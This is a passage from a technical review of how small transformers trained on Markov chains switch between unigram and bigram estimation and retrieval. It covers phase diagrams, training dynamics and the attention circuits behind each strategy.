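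*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested whether transformers make use of such links. The chains had 64 symbols, and in one version all the rows shared an unknown base in which some symbols were much more common than others. After 64 symbols of context, when the current symbol had not appeared before, the transformer's predictions beat a uniform guess by 0.79 bits (0.55 nats). In a control version with a uniform base, where other rows can't help, the gain was less than 0.0005 bits.

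When every row was identical to the base, the order of the symbols carried no information, so using it didn't improve predictions. When the rows differed more, using the order improved the transformer's predictions by 0.263 bits after 64 symbols and the ideal Bayesian predictor's by 0.262 bits. Whether to count symbols or transitions therefore depends on the family of chains as well as the length of the context.

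### Mixtures of simpler and more complex chains

A preference for simple statistics can also be rational when the training mixture contains chains of different orders. With $V$ symbols, a chain of order $s$ has $V^s(V-1)$ free parameters, because it needs a separate row for every possible run of $s$ symbols. *In-Context Occam's Razor* approximates the evidence for each order by how well it fits the sequence, minus half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the length $T$. If the true order is $k$, the log odds of order $k$ against order 1 are then roughly

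$$cT-\frac{(V^{k-1}-1)\,V(V-1)}{2}\ln T,$$

where $c$ is the advantage per symbol of using the longer history. For three symbols and a third-order chain, the second term is $24\ln T$. It dominates when $T$ is small and loses to $cT$ when $T$ is large, so the formula seems to say that every third-order sequence should look first-order at the start.

That conclusion does not follow from an approximation for long sequences. If third-order chains come from the same source as in training, the average log likelihood ratio in their favour is a KL divergence, which is never negative at any length. So if both orders are equally common, an ideal predictor does not on average favour the wrong one, even at the start. It prefers the simpler rule on complex data only if its prior favours simple sequences or the chain depends only weakly on the extra history.

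A two-symbol example shows the second case. Suppose half the training sequences are tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and half come from first-order chains with two unknown rows. Every unknown probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The current sequence comes from a chain that repeats its last symbol 60% of the time. If the transition counts exactly match their expected values, the odds after 20 transitions are 1.4 to 1 in favour of the coin, which has one parameter fewer. The odds are even at about 60 transitions and favour the chain by about 9 to 1 after 200. If the chain repeats its symbol only 55% of the time, the coin remains more likely until about 420 transitions. An ideal predictor would therefore start closer to unigram estimation and move to bigram estimation, and it would move later when the next symbol depends less on the current one.

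The preference for simple rules depends on the training mixture including simple sequences. *In-Context Occam's Razor* found that transformers trained only on third-order chains did not use bigram statistics when given first-order sequences.

The amount of history that matters can also vary within one chain. In a variable-order chain, the number of past symbols needed to determine the next symbol's probabilities depends on what those past symbols are. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) represents such chains as trees, with a branch for each distinction in the history that affects these probabilities. One of its examples has an alphabet of three symbols and a memory of up to five steps, but for some histories the last three steps are enough.

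A predictor that doesn't know the tree has to consider a great many of them. With two symbols and a memory of up to five, there are 458,330. Context-tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. For each context $s$, let $P_e(s)$ be the probability that simple counting gives to the symbols that followed $s$. The method combines two possibilities, that $s$ is enough history or that one more symbol $a$ further back matters:

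$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12P_e(s)+\tfrac12\prod_a P_w(as).$$

At the maximum memory, $P_w(s)$ equals $P_e(s)$, and the calculation works back from there to the empty context. With two symbols and a memory of one, it reduces to comparing a coin with a first-order chain. With more memory, it makes the same trade-off separately for every context. Frequent contexts soon provide enough data to justify using a longer history, while rare ones stay merged with their neighbours.

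In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, Zhou, Tian and Diggavi compare transformers with this method as the optimal standard. In their experiments, transformers with two or more layers could learn variable-order chains from the context, but one-layer transformers failed to.

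## What does a transformer trained on Markov chains do as its context grows?

In most of the settings that Park and colleagues tested, one of the four strategies describes the network at every context length, and extra symbols only give that strategy more data. In a few settings, where two strategies compete, the strategy that best describes the network changes as the context grows. These cases are the most direct evidence of a switch in Markov-chain models. They are easy to confuse with the paper's better-known phase diagram, which varies training steps and task diversity but keeps context length fixed.

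### The experiment

Park and colleagues trained ten networks, each on a different set of chains. The sets doubled in size from 4 chains to 2,048. Each network had two layers and vectors of 64 numbers. It trained for 107,978 steps on batches of 128 new sequences, or 13.8 million sequences of 512 symbols in all. That is an average of about 3.5 million sequences per chain for the smallest set and 6,700 for the largest.

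The experimenters also drew the chains' frequencies at random, so some chains were more common than others. With 64 chains, the most common would typically generate about 7% of the sequences and the rarest about 0.02%. The experimenters report that the exact frequencies had no interesting effect.

Each test of a network uses a chain, either familiar or new, and ten sequences generated from it, one ending in each state. The network's ten predictions form the rows of an estimated transition matrix, which is then compared with the true matrix. Each measurement covers 30 chains, for a total of 300 sequences. The context is 400 symbols long except in experiments that vary its length.

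Their error measure puts the prediction first and the truth second, which changes the reference values from the previous section. For random ten-state chains, a uniform guess has an average error of 0.53 nats with this order, up from 0.37. Predicting the chain's exact long-run symbol frequencies does only slightly better, at about 0.48 nats.

### Two behavioural tests

For the shuffling test described in the first section, the score is

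$$\frac{\text{error after shuffling}-\text{error before}}{\text{error of predicting the chain's long-run frequencies}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If shuffling raises the error from 0.1 to 0.4 nats, for example, and the denominator is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A network that uses only unigram counts should score close to zero, whether it retrieves or estimates.

The other test measures whether predictions lean towards the training chains. The experimenters draw a fresh set of chains, as many as in the training set, and give the network a sequence from a chain that belongs to neither set. They then look for the closest match to the network's estimated matrix in each set:

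$$1-\frac{\text{distance to the nearest training chain}}{\text{distance to the nearest fresh chain}}.$$

A network that ignores its training chains should be about equally far from both sets and score near zero. One that reproduces a training chain exactly scores one. The sequence has to come from an unfamiliar chain, because on a familiar one even pure estimation would end up close to a training chain. (An appendix to the paper describes the average as running over familiar sequences, which would spoil the test. The main text has the version given here.)

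Together, the two scores identify which of the four strategies a network is using. For instance, a network that does worse after shuffling and whose predictions lean towards its training chains is using bigram retrieval. Park and colleagues checked this by measuring the divergence between the network's predictions and those of each strategy, and found it small where the scores implied it should be.

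The differences are easy to see with a more extreme input, the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which a random chain is very unlikely to produce. Networks received this sequence and continued it with the most probable symbol at each step. At a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one point in training) where unigram estimation dominated, the network made the same prediction whatever the last symbol was. At a checkpoint where bigram estimation dominated, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After further training, when bigram retrieval dominated, it produced a different sequence, apparently from the stored chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one third.

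### Predictions as a weighted sum

The tests above give each network a position between extremes, but they don't say how much each strategy contributes. For that, Park and colleagues fit the network's predictions as a weighted sum of the four strategies' predictions $p_a$. They choose the weights $w_a$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\,p_{\text{network}}-\sum_a w_a\,p_a\right\|^2,\qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1.$$

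The weights can't be negative, so strategies can't cancel each other out. The fit uses 300 familiar chains.

The remaining error is around 0.001 in most places and rises to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. If these figures are sums over the ten probabilities, as the formula suggests, a typical probability is off by about 0.01 within a phase and 0.02 at a boundary. The experimenters consider the fit almost perfect and the deviations at the boundaries negligible.

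The deviations look less negligible when compared with the differences between the strategies. On a familiar chain with 400 symbols of context, bigram retrieval gives almost exactly the true row, while bigram estimation differs from it by about 0.016 in the same units. Suppose a network used retrieval on half the sequences and estimation on the other half. The best fit would give each strategy a weight of one half, and the remaining error would be a quarter of 0.016, or 0.004. So at a boundary between these two strategies, an error of 0.005 would not show whether the network was blending the two answers or picking one for each sequence. Blending and picking are easier to tell apart at a boundary between unigram and bigram estimation, because those strategies differ by several times as much.

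Two checks support the choice of strategies. When the experimenters replaced all four with arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicts state 0, the weights stayed roughly constant during training and no phases appeared. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight.

Weights fitted only on familiar chains also track how the error on unfamiliar chains rises and falls during training, but the error they predict is always slightly higher than the network's. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may use bigram retrieval more readily on familiar sequences than on unfamiliar ones. If so, its weights depend on the sequence, as we would expect from the posterior-odds calculation, and a single set of weights per checkpoint can only describe an average.

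### How to read the phase diagram

The standard map has training steps on the horizontal axis and the number of chains on the vertical axis. Each row shows checkpoints from one training run, and different rows show networks trained on different sets of chains. The colour at each point shows the strategy, or mixture of strategies, that best describes that checkpoint after 400 symbols.

| Chains | Early in training | Later | End of training |
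|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | unigram estimation | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |
| 64 | unigram estimation | bigram estimation | mostly bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | unigram estimation | bigram estimation | bigram estimation |

Every change in this table comes from a change in the network's weights. With 64 chains, for example, bigram estimation appears abruptly after about 600 training steps, and bigram retrieval starts to replace it after about 1,000. A network at either checkpoint might use the same strategy from the first symbol of a sequence to the last.

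The boundaries also move when the design changes:

| Change | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Vectors of 256 numbers instead of 64 | bigram estimation needs 1,024 chains instead of 64 |
| Feedforward layers a sixteenth as wide | bigram estimation appears with only 32 chains |
| Feedforward layers four times as wide | with 64 chains, bigram estimation never appears |
| Learned position codes instead of rotary ones | bigram estimation needs 256 chains |
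| Tokens that also encode the last transition | unigram retrieval disappears |
| Two states instead of ten | bigram estimation almost never appears, even with 2,048 chains |
| One or 16 attention heads | little change |

(Rotary codes mark positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares.) A network can only switch between strategies it has learned, so where to look for a switch along the context depends on these boundaries. A number of chains that produces a switch in the baseline network may not produce one in a wider network.

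### Errors that rise and then fall

Context length varies in several of the paper's appendix figures. The clearest case is the network trained on 16 chains, tested at step 26,357, about a quarter of the way through training. Its error on unfamiliar chains first rises and then falls as context grows. Park and colleagues also report this early ascent with 32 chains, after enough training for bigram retrieval to dominate at short context lengths.

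They attribute the rise to bigram retrieval, whose error on an unfamiliar ten-state chain grows as it settles on a single stored chain. They argue that with more context, the network moves to unigram estimation and recovers the lost performance. In their words, the network uses a "context length dependent superposition" of the two strategies.

At best, this recovery leaves the network only slightly better than a uniform guess. Unigram estimation has an error of about 0.48 nats even with unlimited context, compared with 0.53 for a uniform guess, which needs no context. Relying on an unrelated stored chain gives an error of 0.9. If that explanation is right, the network starts with nearly uniform predictions, then relies confidently on a wrong chain, and then returns to nearly uniform predictions. It does not learn the new chain's transitions, and with 16 chains the phase diagram has no bigram-estimation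 phase in which it could.

On familiar chains, the error only falls as the context grows, with both 16 and 64 chains. This agrees with the earlier argument that familiar tasks should show no switch. The ideal predictor for the training data never stops retrieving, so a switch on unfamiliar chains would depart from it.

However, the shape of the error curve would not be enough to establish a switch. A network that always mixed retrieval and bigram estimation in the same proportions could produce a similar curve, because retrieval settles on a chain quickly while estimation improves slowly. Suppose the weight on retrieval is fixed at $w$, and retrieval has settled on a stored chain that resembles the new one no more than chance would predict. After $n$ earlier visits to the current state, the mean squared error, summed over the ten probabilities, is about

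$$0.164\,w^2+\frac{0.82}{n+10}\,(1-w^2).$$

The 0.164 is the average squared distance between two unrelated rows, and the fraction is the squared error of bigram estimation alone. With no context, both strategies guess almost uniformly and the error is 0.08. If $w$ is 0.7, the error rises to 0.11 after 20 symbols and falls to 0.09 after 400, without any change in the weights.

With 16 chains, the transformer has no bigram-estimation phase, which counts against this explanation in that case. The explanation is more plausible with 32 chains, because Park and colleagues estimate that a temporary bigram-estimation phase requires at least about 32.

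It is also hard to tell what the network is doing when the context is long. Unigram estimation gives nearly uniform predictions here, much like those of a network that has become less certain which stored chain to use. The network probably relies less on a single stored chain as the context grows, but the evidence that it starts counting symbols instead is weaker.

### When the context is shuffled

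The other reported switch occurs when the context is deliberately misleading. Park and colleagues shuffled the symbols and measured how well the network predicted the original chain. The error fell at first as the context grew, then levelled off and rose slightly. This is their version of bounded efficacy, a known pattern in which wrongly labelled examples in a prompt help at first and later do harm.

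On this account, the network starts with unigram retrieval. Shuffling doesn't affect symbol frequencies, so the network can still use them to find the right chain and predict from its stored transitions. With more context, bigram estimation takes over and learns the shuffled sequence's transition probabilities, which differ from the original chain's. In the three-state chain from the first section, B follows A 80% of the time. After shuffling, B would follow A only about 35% of the time, which is B's share of all symbols. A bigram estimator would therefore gradually learn that the previous symbol doesn't help predict the next one.

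The description of the test is slightly confusing because Park and colleagues call the error out-of-distribution, which elsewhere in the paper means that the chain is new. Unigram retrieval couldn't find a correct match in memory for a new chain. The explanation works best if the sequences are shuffled versions of familiar chains, so that only their order is unfamiliar.

Identifying a chain from its symbol frequencies is also slow. Even an ideal predictor needs at least about 95 symbols to pick one of 64 chains this way, and by then each state would have appeared nine or ten times. Bigram estimation can therefore become useful before retrieval has finished, which may be why the reported improvement is followed by only a small loss.

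This case is better evidence of two strategies than early ascent is, because the strategies use different information from the same context and shuffling damages only one kind. It still doesn't show that the weight on each strategy changes. A fixed mixture of unigram retrieval and bigram estimation would also improve while retrieval was identifying the chain, and the bigram estimator would assign more probability to the wrong transitions as the counts grew.

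### Away from the boundaries

Park and colleagues also chose checkpoints from the different phases and plotted error against context length for both familiar and unfamiliar chains. At each checkpoint, the network's error follows that of the dominant strategy as the context grows, especially closely for bigram estimation.

A network in the bigram-estimation phase therefore does not appear to start each new sequence with unigram estimation and then switch to bigrams, even though it went through a unigram-estimation phase during training. Starting with unigrams would not help on these chains anyway.

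These graphs show each predictor's error relative to the true chain. This is less direct than comparing the predictions themselves, because two predictors can have the same error and still make different predictions about the next symbol. The separate comparison of predictions described above makes this unlikely at 400 symbols, but it covers only that length.

With 64 chains, the experimenters plotted the error against both context length and training steps. The error on unfamiliar chains drops sharply at around 600 training steps, when bigram estimation appears, and later climbs as bigram retrieval replaces it. This reversal happens over training, so finding a switch as context grows requires holding the training step fixed and comparing the error at different context lengths.

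For the same reason, a switch reported for one checkpoint may not exist at another. Early in training on 16 chains, the network has not yet learned bigram retrieval, so it cannot commit to the wrong chain in the way that explains the early ascent. The curve at step 26,357 describes only that checkpoint and would be misleading as a general description of networks trained on 16 chains.

### How sharp are the changes?

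Park and colleagues write in their abstract that varying the context size or the amount of training produces "at times sharp" transitions between algorithms. The evidence for sharp transitions is much stronger for training than for context size. Bigram estimation appears within a narrow range of training steps around step 600, and they tracked the fitted weights from checkpoint to checkpoint as it appeared.

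They report that the error rises and falls along the context, but they don't say where the switch occurs, how many symbols the change takes, or how closely spaced the tested lengths were. Each measurement averages over 30 chains, so the results could reflect a sudden switch at a different length in each sequence or a slow shift in all of them.

A full map of the fitted weights over context length could have settled more of this, but Park and colleagues did not publish one. Their overview of the phases includes context size as a third variable, and they colour individual curves by strategy. The detailed weights and errors of fit cover only training steps and numbers of chains. A reader can't check from these whether the sum of four strategies fits as well after 20 symbols as after 400, or whether the fit gets worse where the strategy is supposed to change.

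### What later studies add

In 2026, Gibson and colleagues reproduced the phase diagram, including the temporary phase of bigram estimation at intermediate diversity, using ten-state chains and sequences of 256 symbols. But their measure averages over all positions, so a network that retrieved for its first 50 predictions and estimated for the remaining 200 or so would look mostly like an estimator. Their curves over sequence length, discussed in the previous section, describe the ideal strategies and not the trained network.

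Wurgaft and colleagues produced 72 maps for urns, regression and classification, some for different training lengths. They describe each network as a weighted average of one retrieval predictor and one estimation predictor. The weight depends on task diversity and the number of training steps, but not on position in the context. This description worked very well on familiar tasks, where there is little reason to expect the network to switch predictors as the context grows. They leave unfamiliar tasks and the extension to the four strategies for Markov chains to future work, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the early ascent that Park and colleagues found.

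Another replication, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), trained six-layer transformers on six-state chains. It drew 90% of the training sequences from three major chains and the rest from up to 1,024 minor ones. The transformers again used retrieval when there were few minor chains and estimation when there were many. Estimation appeared earlier in training as the number of minor chains increased.

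They also tracked the internal state of a network trained on just three chains, from one position to the next. They represented each chain as a corner of a triangle and plotted the network's internal summary of the context inside it. On familiar sequences, the summary started between the corners and moved towards the correct one as symbols accumulated. Its position closely matched the exact posterior probabilities of the three chains. The network's predictions changed a great deal along the context, but bigram retrieval alone accounts for all of this change.

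On unfamiliar chains, the summary's path depended on task diversity. It stayed inside the triangle in networks trained with few minor chains, as if the new chain were a blend of the three major ones, but moved far outside as the context grew in networks trained with many. Yan and colleagues averaged over 64 sequences at each position, which shows the general path but would blur when any one sequence left the triangle. Their maps compare different networks, and they do not report a single network that first settles on a stored chain and then abandons it.

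Researchers have also varied context length in networks that only estimate. For a transformer trained on first-order and second-order chains, *In-Context Occam's Razor* reports that the gap between bigram and trigram statistics on first-order sequences widens as the context gets shorter. We would expect this even without a switch in strategy, because trigram counts are spread over many more histories, so their predictions are poor at first and approach the bigram predictions only as data accumulate. The two strategies are therefore easiest to tell apart at short contexts, which a map drawn at a single long context length would leave out.

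## How does training decide which strategies a network has?

A network can switch strategies as the context grows only if it learned more than one during training. On Markov chains, small transformers acquire their strategies in a fairly regular order over training steps, and the number of training chains determines which ones they end up with.

### From symbol counts to transition counts

The two-layer networks of Edelman and colleagues, which had no fixed set of chains to retrieve, moved from uniform predictions to unigram estimation early in training. The loss then hardly changed for a long time before suddenly falling almost to the optimum as the networks began to use bigram counts. One-layer networks never showed this second drop. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, networks with three attention heads per layer went from uniform predictions to unigrams, bigrams and then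 trigrams, while networks with a single head got no further than bigrams.

The unigram stage may delay the bigram stage. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains that visit every state equally often, so that unigram counts are no better than a uniform guess. These networks learned bigram estimation much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. But changing the chains may also have made the problem easier in other ways. For example, a two-state chain that visits both states equally often has one free parameter instead of two.

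They attribute the delay to the layers' dependence on each other. To count transitions, the first layer has to attend to the previous symbol, and the second has to match the symbol found there with the current symbol. In a simplified network, the first training step pushes the second layer towards correct matching, but it pushes the first layer towards the current position instead of the previous one, which favours counting symbols. Attention to the previous symbol becomes dominant only at the next step, once the second layer can make some use of it. This explains the order in which the layers learn better than it explains the long plateau, because the simplified network spends little or no time on unigram estimation.

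### Why the jump is sudden

Gibson and colleagues worked out when a reduced transformer learns each strategy if it is trained on an unlimited supply of ten-state chains. Before training, both attention layers spread their weight evenly over the context, so most of the output is already an average of the symbols seen so far. Unigram estimation therefore takes almost no learning.

Looking back and matching are of little use without each other, so training might be expected to stall at this point. Two weak regularities in the data prevent that:

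- A random ten-state chain is back in the same state after two steps 10.8% of the time, averaged over its states, compared with 10% by chance. The symbol before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next symbol than a typical symbol is, which rewards looking one step back.
- The symbols that usually follow the current one tend to sit at positions where the average of everything so far contains slightly more of the current symbol. This rewards matching.

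Both weights grow steadily while the loss barely changes, but attention depends exponentially on them. At position 256, the previous symbol gets 1% of the attention when its weight is 1, 37% when it is 5 and 92% when it is 8. The two abilities also start to reinforce each other, and the loss drops sharply.

To test this account, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removes the first regularity. As the theory predicted, attention to the previous symbol then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

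### How training length affects the jump

The matching effect at position $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. Over a sequence of $N$ symbols these contributions add up to about $\ln N$, and averaging over the sequence divides them by $N$. The matching weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to $\ln N/N$, and the number of training steps before the jump is proportional to

$$\frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

This applies when the network is trained only on its prediction at the end of each sequence. Language models and most of the Markov-chain networks train autoregressively, on a prediction at every position. Averaging the rate over all lengths up to $N$ changes the result to

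$$\frac{2N}{(\ln N)^2}.$$

Lengthening the training sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols should thus delay the jump by a factor of 3.2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. $N$ is the length of the training sequences, not the context length at test.

The formulas also hold only for some training methods. Gibson and colleagues confirmed them with plain stochastic gradient descent and position codes that add a learned bonus for each distance. With AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates, the jump in autoregressive training came after roughly the same number of steps at every training length, because AdamW enlarges weak signals and so cancels the effect of longer sequences. With rotary position codes, the prediction failed altogether. Both Markov-chain phase diagrams come from networks that use AdamW and rotary codes, so the formulas do not predict when those networks jump.

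### The lower threshold: a race between two circuits

With a finite set of chains, the network can also learn retrieval. Gibson and colleagues found that with fewer than about 94 chains, the network goes from unigram estimation to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval. With more, it jumps from unigram estimation to bigram estimation.

They explain the threshold as a race. Bigram estimation takes about the same number of training steps however many chains there are, while retrieval takes longer to learn when there are more chains to store. Suppose the network combines the two predictions as

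$$p=\vartheta\,p_{\text{est}}+(1-\vartheta)\,p_{\text{ret}}.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever estimation gives the correct symbol a higher probability than retrieval does. Each circuit also receives a learning signal proportional to its share of the output. If $\vartheta$ reaches 0.9, the retrieval circuit gets only a tenth of the signal it would get on its own. One circuit's small early lead can therefore grow until the other almost stops learning, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

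The results near the threshold fit this account. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different random starting points, each on 94 chains from the same source. Some learned bigram estimation early, while others still had not learned it after 50,000 steps. All had the same capacity, so a shortage of storage would not explain the difference.

Two interventions tested the race more directly. In one, the researchers cut the learning signal for attention to the previous symbol by 90%, without altering how the network computes its predictions. The network learned bigram estimation more slowly, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the other, they gave the network's last feedforward layer a learned label for the chain that had generated the sequence. The network learned retrieval faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

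Slowing down learning is the cleaner test because it changes only how fast the network learns one of the competing strategies. The label makes retrieval faster to learn, but it also makes retrieval easier and more accurate, because the network no longer has to identify the chain from the context.

### The upper threshold: too many chains to store

A network that learns bigram estimation first may not keep it. Bigram retrieval has a lower loss on familiar chains, so above the lower threshold the network slowly drifts back towards retrieval. Classifiers can stop using the context in a similar way. Wurgaft and colleagues explain such reversals as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity.

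The drift takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of bigram estimation until the training loss fell below the best that estimation can achieve, which requires some memorisation. They fitted the delay with a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(K_2-K)^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ is about 7,000. This term is four times as large for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and 36 times as large for 6,000. At 7,000 it becomes infinite, so a network trained on more chains than that should keep using estimation.

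The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because a network that has not yet drifted might still drift with more training. A second estimate uses the share of chains the network has memorised, which falls steadily above about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000 if the trend continued. The two estimates are roughly the same size but do not match exactly.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to storage and decoding. In a simplified retrieval network, adding a layer to the part that summarises the context hardly changed the number of chains at which retrieval lost its advantage. Removing a layer from the part that turns the summary into predictions cut this threshold by a factor of ten. Enlarging the summary raised the threshold roughly exponentially until the summary held about 100 numbers, as many as a full ten-state transition matrix. So the hard part seems to be converting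 a compact summary into the right transition probabilities for thousands of chains.

Parameter counts also suggest that the transformer has limited room to store the chains. Seven thousand ten-state chains have 630,000 free parameters, but the transformer has only about 91,000 weights. Near the upper threshold, it could at best store rough versions of the chains or a fraction of them.

Two papers from late 2026 derive related results mathematically. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates when each strategy becomes learnable for documents that need only unigram counts. In its model, the amount of data needed for estimation does not depend on the number of topics, while retrieval needs more training tokens than the topics have free parameters. With enough topics, estimation therefore becomes learnable first. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context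 learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) exactly solves the training of a simplified attention layer on regression.

However, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the order in the Markov-chain experiments. In Park and colleagues' 64-chain network, retrieval began to replace bigram estimation after about 1,000 training steps. By then the network had been trained on 65 million symbols, more than 11,000 for each free parameter of the chains, so the data were sufficient to learn the chains long before the weights had adapted to them.

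### How the design moves the boundaries

Most of the effects of network design that Park and colleagues report can be understood as changes to the speed or capacity of one of the competing strategies. Wider vectors raised the number of chains needed for bigram estimation, although a wider network can still represent that strategy. Park and colleagues conclude that a wider network learns retrieval relatively faster. According to Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, it should also be able to store more chains.

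Wider networks tend towards retrieval only when all networks are trained with the same total computation. When they are trained for the same number of steps, wider networks look better at estimation, because they do more computation and learn more in each step. Park and colleagues argue that Kirsch and colleagues confused the effect of size with the effect of this extra computation when they claimed that larger models are better at general-purpose in-context learning.

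With computation held equal, a network four times as wide trains for about a sixteenth of the steps, or roughly 6,700, because it has about 16 times as many weights. That is still more than ten times the 600 or so steps that the standard network needs for its jump. Unless the jump comes much later in wide networks, they have enough time to learn bigram estimation, so faster retrieval explains its absence better than shorter training does.

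The width of the feedforward layers has a similar effect. These layers store much of the network's information about the chains it was trained on, so narrowing them impairs retrieval more than estimation.

The small number of parameters helps to explain why bigram estimation was so rare with two states, even with 2,048 chains. Together, these chains have only 4,096 free parameters, while 64 ten-state chains have 5,760. The number of chains is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has to memorise when the chains differ in size. Retrieval and bigram estimation are also harder to tell apart here, because almost any new two-state chain closely matches one of the 2,048.

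Position codes affect how easily the network learns to look one symbol back. Rotary codes represent the distance between two positions directly. Learned codes give each position its own vector, so the network has to learn which positions are adjacent. This may be why learned codes delayed bigram estimation. With learned codes and 128 chains, the network used unigram retrieval long before either bigram strategy appeared. Its error on familiar chains fell smoothly throughout, but its error on unfamiliar chains changed abruptly when bigram estimation appeared. A training curve can therefore look smooth even when the network changes strategy in a way that greatly affects its performance on new tasks.

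When each token includes the last transition, the network doesn't need to look back. Bigram retrieval is then easy to learn and more accurate than unigram retrieval, which explains why the unigram phase of retrieval disappears.

### One prompt, different checkpoints

Two checkpoints of the same model can respond to the same prompt with different strategies. One example is Park and colleagues' network, trained on 64 chains and given 400 symbols from an unfamiliar chain. The errors below are for ideal predictors and measure the divergence, in nats, of the prediction from the truth.

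| Checkpoint | Dominant strategy | Error of that strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Before about step 600 | unigram estimation | 0.34 |
| Shortly after the jump | bigram estimation | 0.08 |
| End of training | mostly bigram retrieval | up to about 0.6 |

The prompt has the same length and contains the same evidence each time, yet the last checkpoint may do worse than the first.

A network like Gibson and colleagues' usually never acquires bigram estimation if it is trained on fewer than about 94 chains, and should never acquire bigram retrieval if it is trained on more than about 7,000. These thresholds suggest looking between them for a switch from retrieval to bigram estimation as the context grows. The best candidates are checkpoints from the slow drift back to retrieval, when both strategies still contribute to the predictions. Further training could move the switch to longer contexts or remove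 it as retrieval takes over.

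## Which circuits carry out retrieval and estimation?

A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Gibson and colleagues traced one for each of the four strategies in their two-layer transformers. The circuits for bigram retrieval and bigram estimation start the same way and differ mainly in the second attention layer.

In the earlier sequence A B C A B C C A B A, the network has to predict the symbol after the last A.

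### Estimation: the statistical induction head

In the first attention layer, every position attends to the position before it and records the symbol there. The B in position 2, for example, becomes "B, preceded by A". In the second attention layer, the last position, which holds an A, attends to the positions whose recorded symbol is also A. These are positions 2, 5 and 9, which all hold a B. The layer averages the three symbols and gives B a probability of 100%, the same as the raw bigram counts.

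Edelman and colleagues prove that two attention layers with one head each are enough for this, by constructing the weights. They divide the vector at each position into three slots. The first slot holds the current symbol, and the first layer copies the previous symbol into the second slot. The second layer compares the current symbol at the last position with the previous symbol at every position. It then averages the current symbols at the positions that match and writes the result into the third slot, which the network uses for its prediction.

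The trained network that Gibson and colleagues traced reaches the same result in more steps. Its first feedforward layer re-encodes each pair of symbols before the matching, and its second converts the average into a prediction.

The average doesn't show how many positions went into it, so three Bs from three matches give the same result as 30 from 30. Gibson and colleagues' simplified version of the circuit, which has no feedforward layers, uses the raw average as its prediction, without the imaginary observations of add-one counting.

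An induction head also needs earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If there are none, the attention weights must still sum to one, so in the simplified circuit they spread evenly over the context, and the circuit outputs the frequency of each symbol. This could make a network move from unigram to bigram estimation as its context grows, even though starting with unigrams doesn't improve its predictions on the data. The last feedforward layer of a full network might learn to correct for this.

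### Retrieval: the task recognition head

Here, too, the first attention layer records the previous symbol. The first feedforward layer then turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer does no matching, and simply averages these vectors over the whole context:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, an internal summary of the context that later layers use to identify the task. The last feedforward layer combines it with the current symbol and outputs the corresponding row of a stored transition matrix.

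To see how an average can identify a chain, suppose the network has stored only chains 1 and 2 from the section on the four strategies. Let $\lambda$ be a single number, the logarithm of how much more probable a transition is under chain 1 than under chain 2. It is 1.39 for A→B, 1.25 for B→C, 0.41 for C→A, and −0.69 for both C→C and B→A. Averaged over the nine pairs in the sequence, this comes to 0.68. Multiplying by nine gives 6.1, the logarithm of 441, which is the odds that bigram retrieval reached on the same sequence. The last layer should therefore output chain 1's row for A, with 80% for B. (In the trained network, the vector has 64 numbers and the encoding is learned.)

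On long sequences from chain 1, this average settles at about 0.51, and on long sequences from chain 2 at about −0.64. After nine pairs from chain 1 it is typically off by about 0.3, and after 100 pairs by about 0.09, because the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs. Pooling therefore makes retrieval more accurate as the context grows. When a network has stored 128 chains, their averages lie closer together, so it takes a longer context to tell which one the task vector is approaching.

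Every pair contributes to the task vector, whatever the current symbol is. After only A B C, an induction head has no earlier C to use. But the pairs A→B and B→C already favour chain 1 by 14 to 1, so retrieval predicts A next with a probability of 59%, close to the true 60%.

The first feedforward layer is essential to this circuit. Without it, the vector for a pair would be the sum of separate contributions from its first and second symbols, and averaging would leave only the symbol frequencies. The repeating sequences A B A B and A A B B would then produce the same task vector in the long run, despite having very different transitions.

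### All four circuits

The unigram circuits are simpler because the first attention layer averages all the symbols instead of recording the previous one.

| Strategy | First attention layer | First feedforward layer | Second attention layer | Second feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | averages all symbols | turns the average into a prediction | not needed | not needed |
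| Unigram retrieval | averages all symbols | adds the current symbol | minor role | completes the lookup |
| Bigram estimation | records the previous symbol | encodes the pair | averages what followed the current symbol | turns the average into a prediction |
| Bigram retrieval | records the previous symbol | encodes the pair | averages all pairs | looks up the row for the current symbol |

Pooling also appears in networks trained on other data. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer whose first layer joins each item with its label and whose second layer aggregates these pairs over the context, whereas an induction head would retrieve a single label. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in language models, between induction heads and the heads that build task summaries.

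### Removing connections

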